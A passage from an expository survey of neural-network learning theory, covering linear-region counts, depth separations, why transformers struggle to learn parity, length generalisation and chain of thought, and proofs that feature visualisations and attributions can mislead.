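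Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner has an expected error of about $\lambda/n$ after $n$ examples, where error is a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities. A network with a million weights can therefore learn as efficiently as a much smaller model if its $\lambda$ is small. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities and that $n$ is large.

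A Bayesian learner averages over all weights, but SGD follows one path and stops, so the theory may not predict which solutions gradient descent selects. Levine calls this a central open question. The results on seven-bit functions and the random search of Chiang and colleagues suggest that the theory might predict them, at least on small problems. In both cases, training tends to find the functions that fill more of the weight space.

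Parity is the obvious test for this version of the Bayesian idea, but it isn't yet a counterexample. The earlier argument against SGD as a Bayesian learner used a prior based on description length, which makes parity functions very probable. The prior here is the share of weight settings that compute each function, and that share could be tiny for a parity of 50 bits. Settling the question would require comparing the volume of weight settings that compute the parity with the volume that merely memorise the training examples.

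## How many linear pieces a network can have, and how many it has

Random networks with seven binary inputs tend to compute simple functions. When the inputs can be any numbers, researchers often measure the complexity of a ReLU network by counting its linear pieces. A ReLU neuron is linear except where it switches on or off, so the whole network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. The pieces are the straight segments of the network's graph when there is one input, and regions of the input space when there are more.

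The largest number of pieces a network can have, over all possible weights, became a standard measure of what depth adds. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proved that this maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. With one input, $L$ layers of $n$ neurons can produce on the order of $n^L$ pieces, while a single layer of $nL$ neurons produces at most $nL + 1$. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) states that the maximum can quantify a network's expressivity. But training may never find weights that reach it.

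### A thousand pieces from twenty neurons

The clearest example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It uses the tent map:

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. It has two linear pieces on this interval, and a network needs two neurons to compute it.

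Suppose a second copy takes this output as its input. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $t(x)$ falls back to 0, and the output traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces.

| Copies of the tent map | Neurons | Pieces | Neurons needed in a single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
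| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

A single layer needs so many neurons because each one adds at most one bend. The sum of two functions has at most as many pieces as the two have in total, but feeding one into the other can multiply their numbers of pieces. A network with $l$ layers of $m$ neurons therefore has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces.

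Telgarsky turned this into a classification problem with $2^k$ evenly spaced points, labelled 0 and 1 in alternation. A function with few pieces can't change its answer often enough, so it gets at least this share of the points wrong:

$$\frac{2^k - 4(2m)^l}{3 \cdot 2^k}$$

For $k = 20$, a network with two layers of 100 neurons gets at least 28% of the points wrong, while twenty copies of the tent map, with 40 neurons in total, get every point right.

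In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general theorem of this kind, called a depth separation. For every $k$, he constructed a network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ neurons that differs by at least 1/64 on average from any ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons. For $k$ up to 12, the deep network itself has more than $2^k$ neurons, so the theorem doesn't show that depth reduces the number of neurons needed. It does show this at $k = 13$, but the deep network then has 4,402 layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a smaller deep network, made of $k^2 + 2$ copies of the tent map, is enough once $k$ is large.

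A network with many pieces also can't necessarily shape each one separately. Telgarsky's deep network can give alternating labels to about $2^{k^3}$ points. But if on the order of $k^9$ points have random labels, networks of the same size will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever their weights, because they have too few parameters to fit an arbitrary pattern.

### Changing the weights slightly

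The tent construction relies on every peak reaching exactly 1 and every valley reaching exactly 0. Changing the weights 2 and 4 to 1.8 and 3.6 in all ten copies lowers each tent's peak to 0.9 and reduces the number of pieces from 1,024 to 628. If we lower the peaks to 1/2, only two pieces remain, because the later copies pass their input through unchanged.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and found that this greatly reduced the number of pieces. One reason is that each copy of the tent map doubles small errors. Successive copies move a valley at 0.05, instead of 0, to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8. The piece next to it then no longer crosses 1/2, so the next copy doesn't split it. The Klee-Minty cube depends on a similar coincidence among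 its numbers.

However, this fragility only partly explains why ordinary networks have few pieces. If every peak is lowered by 10%, the number of pieces still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 per copy. Networks with ordinary starting weights aren't slightly noisy tent maps, so we need a different argument to count their pieces.

### Counting pieces at random starting weights

A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To cross it many times within a short interval, the sum must rise and fall many times, either steeply over a wide range or within a narrow range that contains the threshold. Ten copies of the tent map swing steeply, with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024 on each piece. Practitioners scale random starting weights to keep slopes moderate, and a typical neuron's sum then crosses its threshold only a few times.

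Hanin and Rolnick turned this into a theorem. For a network with one input and random weights, the average number of pieces in an interval $I$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pieces in } I] \approx |I| \cdot T \cdot N$$

where $|I|$ is the interval's length, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $T$ is the number of bends in the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The sign $\approx$ means "proportional to", and the constant depends on how the weights and biases are drawn. The same formula applies along any straight line through a space with many inputs.

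Depth can still affect the constant. For ReLU networks, the upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the sum of $1/n_j$ over the layers, where $n_j$ is the width of layer $j$. Ten layers of 100 neurons give a sum of 0.1, but ten layers of two neurons give 5. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit on the number of pieces only for networks much wider than they are deep.

For several inputs, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted activation regions, the sets of inputs for which the same neurons are on. A network always has at least as many of these as it has linear regions. With $d$ inputs, the average number per unit of volume is at most

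$$\frac{(cN)^d}{d!} \quad \text{if } N \ge d, \qquad 2^N \quad \text{if } N \le d$$

where $c$ depends on the slopes and biases. The second case is easy to overlook. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so for a network of 192 neurons the bound is $2^{192}$. That excludes nothing, since 192 neurons have only $2^{192}$ combinations of on and off. A single layer can also reach $2^N$ regions in that case. So the theorem doesn't show that image networks have few regions overall, and the evidence about them comes from lines and planes through the space of images.

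### Counting pieces during training

Training could increase the count, because the theorem doesn't rule out slopes growing or thresholds lining up. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks to a test accuracy of 95–98% and counted the exact number of pieces along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. Before training, the networks had about one piece per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value for all 20 passes through the data.

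In their second paper, they tried to increase the number of pieces. Having many pieces should help a network memorise random labels, so they trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on digits with some labels randomised. Their theory predicts about 96 pieces along a line, one for each neuron, while suitable weights could give on the order of 33,000. The network had only slightly more pieces when it memorised more labels. They also trained the same architecture on random labels for points in a plane. It started with about 4,608 regions, or $96^2/2$, and never exceeded a small multiple of that, whatever the learning rate. On the hardest version, training failed without a sharp rise in the number of regions.

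These were small networks with simple data. Later work supports the same conclusion but adds limited evidence. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports similar results on the average number of regions for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 4,400 regions for networks with two layers of 128 neurons and about 7,060 for networks with four such layers. The theoretical limit for the four-layer networks is $4.4 \times 10^{15}$. Because these region counts are estimates rather than exact counts, they are weaker evidence than the measurements on MNIST.

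Some papers do not distinguish the maximum number of regions from the typical number. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) says that Montúfar and colleagues showed that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but does not mention that this is the maximum number. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) keeps this distinction when it extends the lower bound to transformers, stating that some configuration of the weights achieves the bound.

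### Targets too deep to learn

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent fails to produce a sawtooth even when the sawtooth is the target and the network is deep enough to represent it.

They proved that gradient descent on a deep network can't learn a target in a reasonable number of steps if wide three-layer networks can't weakly approximate it, which means doing slightly better than a trivial answer. As with parity, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the network's derivatives. At ordinary starting weights, these derivatives vary smoothly with the input, and a wide three-layer network can approximate any such smooth function of a few inputs. If a derivative correlated noticeably with the target, a wide three-layer network could therefore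 weakly approximate the target by approximating that derivative. So if no such network can do that, the gradient must be almost zero and the weights hardly move.

Malach and colleagues applied this to a version of Telgarsky's function that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ equal stripes, labelled alternately +1 and −1. For $n = 100$, a network with ten layers of 100 neurons has a loss of at least 0.9999, while always answering 0 gives a loss of 1. The gradient vanishes because a derivative whose slope is at most $s$ barely changes from one stripe to the next, so neighbouring stripes cancel and leave an average correlation of at most $s/2^{n+1}$. With $n = 50$, this bound is below $10^{-15}s$. With $n = 10$, it is $s/2048$, which is not small enough to rule out learning.

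They conclude that essentially no target is both efficiently learnable and "truly deep", meaning that shallow networks can't even weakly approximate it. They also prove a version for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm can efficiently beat the trivial answer on a class of targets exactly when a fixed, reasonably short list of features can do so, with only their weights depending on the target.

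The theorem about gradient descent assumes exact gradients, smooth activations (so not ReLU), and a fixed number of inputs. Malach and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU, but point out that SGD would be much harder to cover, because SGD with one example per step can emulate any efficient learner.

This weakens a common argument for depth. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still calls depth separations, including Telgarsky's, "solid theoretical justification" for deep architectures. These results show that deep networks can represent more functions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. But if training can't find the functions that prove the advantage, the results can't explain why deeper networks do better after training.

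Some depth separations don't have this problem. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, among others, found functions that networks of depth 3 can approximate accurately with a modest number of neurons, while networks of depth 2 need exponentially many. Malach and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover these functions, because a network of depth 2 seems able to approximate them roughly. When they wrote, it was not yet known whether deeper networks can learn these functions to any accuracy.

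### A depth advantage that training can use

Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, answered a version of this question for one simple target function, which is 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside it. The ball's radius is between 1 and 2.

The first of the two architectures compared has one hidden layer and outputs a weighted sum of its neurons. The second also clips that sum, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping makes the task much easier, because the sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside. Without clipping, the sum has to be flat on both sides and drop sharply at the boundary.

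For a particular sequence of input distributions, Safran and Lee proved that gradient descent on the second architecture can learn the ball to any accuracy, with only polynomial growth in the number of examples, neurons and steps. No algorithm that outputs a network of the first type can get the average squared error below a constant divided by $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, unless it runs for exponentially long. With 100 inputs, $1/d^4$ is $10^{-8}$, so this result rules out only extremely accurate shallow networks. It therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem of Malach and colleagues, which concerns targets that shallow networks can't approximate even roughly. For other distributions, Safran and Lee proved that standard gradient descent on the shallow architecture can't get the error below a fixed constant in a reasonable time.

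The result is narrow. Gradient descent trains only the output neuron, while the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so the network doesn't learn its own features. Safran and Lee also acknowledge that the second architecture isn't strictly a network of depth 3, because it has no weights after the clipping. They cite an earlier experiment in which networks of depth 3 learned such balls better than networks of depth 2, even when the shallow ones had many more weights. For networks deeper than four layers, they describe a known barrier to proving any depth separation if the target has moderate slopes and is efficient to compute. A similar theorem explaining why fifty layers work better than ten is therefore unlikely.

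### What the maximum can establish

If a task needs more linear pieces than an architecture can have, no training method will make that architecture solve it exactly. Theorists also use such maximum counts to bound a network's VC dimension. The maximum is the right quantity in both cases because the conclusion has to hold for all weights.

The maximum number of linear pieces is a poor guide to what a trained network computes, and we can infer little even from the actual number. In the MNIST experiments, networks had about as many pieces before training as afterwards, when they classified at least 95% of the digits correctly. Randomising the labels also hardly changed the number. Training mostly changed the positions and slopes of the pieces.

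Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that a network of depth $d$ starts with exactly $2^d$ pieces and keeps them throughout training. On convex functions of one input, these networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than networks with ordinary random starting weights. The extension of the method to more inputs and other functions is preliminary. But the experiment shows that the low counts come partly from how people initialise and train networks, so another method could change them.

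Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by allowing more complicated functions. They cite Ba and Caruana, who found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate trained deep ones. If a shallow network can represent what a deep one has learned, the deep network's advantage in those cases must be that it learns the function more easily.

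## Transformers and parity: what can be built and what can be trained

A deep network can represent Telgarsky's sawtooth, but training doesn't find it. Transformers have a similar problem with parity, although the first theorem on the subject seemed to show that no suitable weights exist. The task is to compute the parity of all the bits in a string, so there is no hidden subset to find and Kearns's theorem doesn't apply. A recurrent network reads the string one symbol at a time and updates a small memory, so it can do the task by flipping one stored bit at every 1. A transformer has no such memory because it processes all the positions in parallel.

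### How much one symbol can matter

A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers that also encodes the symbol's position. Positions exchange information through self-attention. In every layer, the network computes a score $a_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives position $i$ the weighted average of all the lists $y_j$:

$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, y_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{w=1}^{n} e^{a_{iw}}}$$

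A small ordinary network then combines this average with the position's own list. Most layers have several heads, each of which computes such an average using its own scores. The answer comes from the last layer at one position.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one of the $n$ input symbols changes the output by at most a constant divided by $n$. If all attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, the weight on any single position is at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, which is about 0.007 for $A = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. In the first layer, a change to the symbol at position $i$ affects the other positions only through their attention averages, in which position $i$ has a weight of order $1/n$.

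In the second layer, the change reaches another position partly through position $i$, which has changed a lot but has a tiny weight. It also arrives through the remaining positions, which may have most of the weight but have each changed only by order $1/n$. The total change is again of order $1/n$, and the same reasoning works for every later layer, with a larger constant each time.

This is a problem for parity because flipping any bit changes the right answer. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings get closer, and the predicted probabilities approach 50%. The theorem limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a network that assigns a 50.01% probability of being odd to odd strings and 49.99% to even strings still classifies every string correctly.

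The proof assumes that the number of layers and the size of the weights stay fixed as strings get longer. It also assumes that every operation is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in its input. For hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, Hahn proves a stronger theorem that makes no assumption about the weights. Fixing a small fraction of the bits can draw all the heads to them, so that the output depends on only a constant number of the other bits. The network therefore gets parity wrong on long strings. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits for ordinary soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

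Neither theorem gives much information about strings of ordinary length. With $A = 5$, the bound on a single attention weight is above 1, and so rules nothing out, until the string has more than 22,000 symbols. Hahn also points out that for any fixed maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly.

### Parity with two layers

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly on strings of every length. The input has a start symbol at position 0, so a string of $n-1$ bits occupies $n$ positions. Let $k$ be the number of ones.

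1. In the first layer, a head with equal weights averages over all positions, which gives every position the number $k/n$.
2. Each position $i$ compares its own number with $k$. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours the odd positions and another favours the even ones. The difference between their averages shows whether position $k$ is odd or even.

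For the string 101, $k$ is 2, so the mark lands on position 2, and the network answers "even". When $n$ is even, the output before conversion to a probability is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The sign is always right, but the size shrinks as Hahn's theorem requires. With $c = 1$, the probability of "odd" for the string 101 is 47.6%. With 100 positions, it differs from 50% by only about 0.004 percentage points. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

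They restored the lost confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Suppose the list contains $s$, $-s$ and zeros elsewhere. If $\epsilon = 0$, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first two entries a fixed size, however small $s$ was, so the output depends only on the sign of $s$. An arbitrarily small change in $s$ around zero can then flip the signs of both entries, so the operation isn't Lipschitz and Hahn's proof doesn't cover it. But every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of sets $\epsilon$ to a small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the theorem apply again. In their test with a positive $\epsilon$, the network was more confident but still moved closer to guessing as strings got longer.

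Suitable weights therefore exist, but training did not find them. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their construction, as well as many other settings, and none learned parity. To see why, they took the hand-built network and varied the one weight that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. The loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly return to 1 from a nearby value. An error of 1% in this weight turns a count of 100 into 101, which has the wrong parity.

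They also trained transformers to report whether the first bit of a string is 1. The networks learned this much easier function, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. If the first position has an attention score of 5 and all others have 0, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying all the scores by $\log n$ removed the problem completely. When they trained transformers to translate sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them on longer ones, the same change raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. The effect that Hahn described therefore causes trouble in practice, even on functions that transformers can learn.

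### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

The oscillating loss could have been a defect of one clumsy construction. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer which computes parity has the same problem on long enough strings. Their measure is average sensitivity. Write bits as +1 and −1, and let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Then

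$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\big|^2\Big]$$

If $f$ only outputs +1 or −1, this is the average number of bits whose flipping changes the answer.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Value for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | $n$ | 100 |
| Majority of all bits | roughly $\sqrt{n}$ | about 8 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of all bits | $1/n$ | 0.01 |

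Hahn and Rofin proved that, to compute a function whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the string's length $n$, a transformer needs either weights that grow with $n$ or layer normalisation that magnifies small differences more and more as $n$ grows. Strong magnification is fragile because it happens only when the numbers entering layer normalisation are almost equal, and a slight change to the weights usually spreads them out.

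They then measured how far the output moves if somebody shifts all the weights $\theta$ by a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert = \rho}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big]$$

This quantity is called sharpness. For a wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, it is at least about 1 on long enough strings, however small $\rho$ is. A network that always outputs 0 would also have an average squared error of 1, so the shifted network does little or no better on average. The theorem requires each list to contain more than 12 times as many numbers as the network has layers. Real transformers easily satisfy this. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers.

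The theorem explains why training on short strings does not ensure correct answers on long ones. Even if some weights compute parity at every length, training would have to find them exactly, because any small deviation ruins the answers once the strings are long enough. The proof also shows that sensitive transformers occupy only a small part of the weight space, which fits the finding that transformers with random weights tend to have low sensitivity.

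Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of one fixed length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. Unlike Chiang and Cholak's networks, some of these did learn parity, and Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority, first bit and mean it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

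They also tested random functions of 10 bits, which nobody had chosen for their difficulty. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and had it label all of them. The functions it produced were less sensitive than the originals. When the researchers trained new transformers on all 1,024 labels of each function, the less sensitive functions also had flatter minima.

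This is good evidence that sensitivity makes minima sharp, but weaker evidence that sharpness is what stops training, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path gradient descent takes. They also proved it only for encoders, in which every position sees the whole string, while most language models are decoders, in which a position sees only what came before it. And the theorem doesn't specify how long a string must be before a given deviation from the solution hurts performance. Furman and colleagues explain the difficulty of parity by a very flat region far from the solution. The two explanations are compatible, because gradient descent could first have almost no slope to follow and then have to find a very narrow minimum.

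### Programs as a measure of simplicity

Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. A transformer can easily learn to copy strings of distinct symbols and then fail on longer strings with repeated ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of simplicity for transformers based on RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be translated into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues' version, RASP-L, is further restricted to operations that seemed learnable. Its programs use only small integers, and they can compare two positions or step to the next one but can't do arithmetic with positions.

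"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs than it was trained on (length generalisation) if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. RASP-L is based on the transformer architecture, so the choice of language is less arbitrary than in general measures of description length.

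In one experiment, the target was the AND of 20 bits, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A learner that prefers functions of few bits should ignore those five. The transformer instead gave the right answer on all test strings with a 0 among those five bits. In RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and excluding the last five positions would take more code.

The conjecture also fit the results on seven standard tasks. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on counting, finding the most common symbol, sorting and copying distinct symbols, all of which have short RASP-L programs. They failed to generalize on addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols, for which Zhou and colleagues found no such program. On parity, they did no better than chance on strings at least five tokens longer than those in training.

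That nobody has found a program is only weak evidence that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, therefore used C-RASP, a language defined precisely enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that have some property, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine yes-or-no results. It can compute majority by counting the ones and the zeros and comparing the counts. Parity requires testing whether the number of ones is even, and Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do this, even if it can also use repeating patterns of positions and look at close neighbours. Repeating patterns allow a program to test whether a string of identical letters has even length, because positions alternate between odd and even, but not whether a string with ones scattered through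 it has an even number of them.

They also proved a guarantee for a hypothetical learner that is given the right answers for all strings up to length $n/2$. Among the transformers that reproduce these answers, the learner picks one whose complexity is almost as low as possible. Complexity here combines the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is right on all strings up to length $n$. This holds because limited complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string, and the learner rejects it once the training data include that string.

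This learner isn't gradient descent, and Huang and colleagues leave the training dynamics to future work. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports a guarantee of the same idealised kind for a later variant of the language. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, the training length that counts as "large enough" grows faster than any computable function. For a restricted part of the language, which matches transformers with fixed precision, an exponential length is enough. These are worst-case results too, and they don't imply that a simple program such as majority needs long training strings.

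In experiments, the idealised theory predicted the results of real training surprisingly well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings that simple finite-state machines can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four. The researchers chose the training settings using performance on lengths up to 100, so only the strings longer than that were a fresh test. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

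C-RASP's clearest wrong prediction also involves parity. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive known theory of length generalisation, but describes a case where it fails, using strings with at most $k$ ones for some fixed $k$. A C-RASP program can recognise an even number of ones in these strings by comparing the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise. In experiments they didn't, even for small $k$. The mismatch may arise because the theory's guarantee puts no limit on the training length.

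### Does pretraining remove the limits?

All these experiments started from random weights, whereas people mostly use transformers that have already been trained on huge amounts of text. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) examines how this pretraining affects the architecture's abilities. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues applies only to transformers trained from scratch, but they cite a 2022 study by Cem Anil and others in which pretrained language models, after further training on reasoning problems, still generalised poorly to longer ones. The models in that study were far weaker than current ones.

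The theorems about fixed weights still apply after pretraining, because their proofs don't depend on where the weights came from. If a pretrained encoder computes parity in one pass, its weights are as fragile on long strings as any others that do so. Pretraining might make such weights easier to find, but it can also teach a model to avoid computing parity in one pass.

### Writing the steps down

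A language model produces one token at a time and reads its own earlier output before producing the next. It can therefore store intermediate results in the text, an arrangement that researchers call a scratchpad or chain of thought. For parity, the model can write down the running parity $t_i$ after each bit $x_i$:

$$t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}$$

where $\oplus$ is the XOR of two bits. Each step depends on only two symbols, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for every finite-state machine, so their theorem no longer predicts sharp minima. In their experiment, sharpness stayed low even on strings of about 300 bits.

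Writing out intermediate tokens changes the expressivity result even more. Hahn's theorem assumes a fixed number of layers between the input and the answer, but each token the model writes before answering adds another pass through all of them. Chiang and Cholak cite proofs that a transformer with an unlimited number of output steps can compute anything a computer can, though these proofs cover only expressivity, not training.

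Training does find weights that compute parity if the format is right. Zhou and colleagues put a label in front of each bit, so that the string 00110 became a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The transformer wrote the label of every 1 with the running parity after it, which for this string gives + c − d +. Some networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings, and all of those trained on up to 40 bits were. The labels matter because each step needs only two symbols, but the transformer still has to find them in a long text, and attention to a single position can fade as the text grows.

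Addition also depends on the format. With similar labels, transformers that wrote the sum from the last digit to the first could extend long chains of carries to 50-digit numbers. Transformers that wrote the sum in the usual order could do this only when Zhou and colleagues deliberately included many long carries in the training data, because the first digit may depend on every carry after it. A scratchpad can also hurt performance. For finding the most common symbol, one scratchpad format that seems natural to people needed a longer RASP-L program than the task itself, and it slowed training and made the final answers worse.

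Another option is to repeat the computation inside the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems. Training uses the final answers but no written steps. On tasks including parity, copying and addition, this method generalised to longer inputs better than the paper's baselines.

Transformers can therefore compute parity for any fixed length, and they can also compute it by writing out their steps. But when they are trained from scratch and rewarded only for an immediate answer, they usually fail to learn a rule for parity that works on longer strings. Given these results, we should expect errors when a current language model gives the parity of a long string without writing anything down. If it writes out every step and still gets the answer wrong, none of these theorems explains the mistake. A more likely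 cause is that it lost its place or copied a bit incorrectly.

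## Feature visualisation and attribution: proofs that explanations can mislead

Nobody can tell why a trained network gives a certain answer just by reading its weights, so researchers use methods that turn its behaviour into a picture or a list of scores. Theorists have proved that these explanations can be worthless to an observer trying to predict what the network will do on other inputs. As in earlier proofs, they construct functions on which the method fails.

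### Pictures and scores

Feature visualisation searches for the input that most strongly activates one unit of a network. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel, a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the search follows gradients, as training does, but it changes the image and leaves the weights alone:

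$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is the step size. The search usually starts from random noise. If the unit detects cats, the final picture should show something like ears or whiskers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the plain method often produces fine, noise-like patterns, similar to those in adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network). A common remedy is to transform the image at random after each step, which favours more natural-looking patterns.

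Feature attribution explains one output at a time. It gives every input feature a score for how much it contributed, such as a score each for the income and the debts in a loan application. Integrated Gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for example an all-black image, and averages the slope along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

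SHAP borrows its formula from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and the others vary at random. With $d$ features in total, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in $v$ when feature $j$ joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join.

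For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give each feature a score of 1/2. In Integrated Gradients, the slope with respect to each feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so it averages 1/2. In SHAP, if missing features are set to 0, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/2.

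Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the baseline output (for SHAP, the average output). They are also linear, so if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Both properties sound desirable, and the impossibility theorem for attribution uses them.

### How a trained network processes the pictures

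In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations no longer reflect how it behaves on photographs. They then ask whether the visualisations are reliable when nobody has tampered with the network.

Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception-V1, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, by visualising units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes, fed them back into the network, and compared the activations with those from photographs, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity scores so that two photographs of the same class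 would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a picture of the cat unit was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

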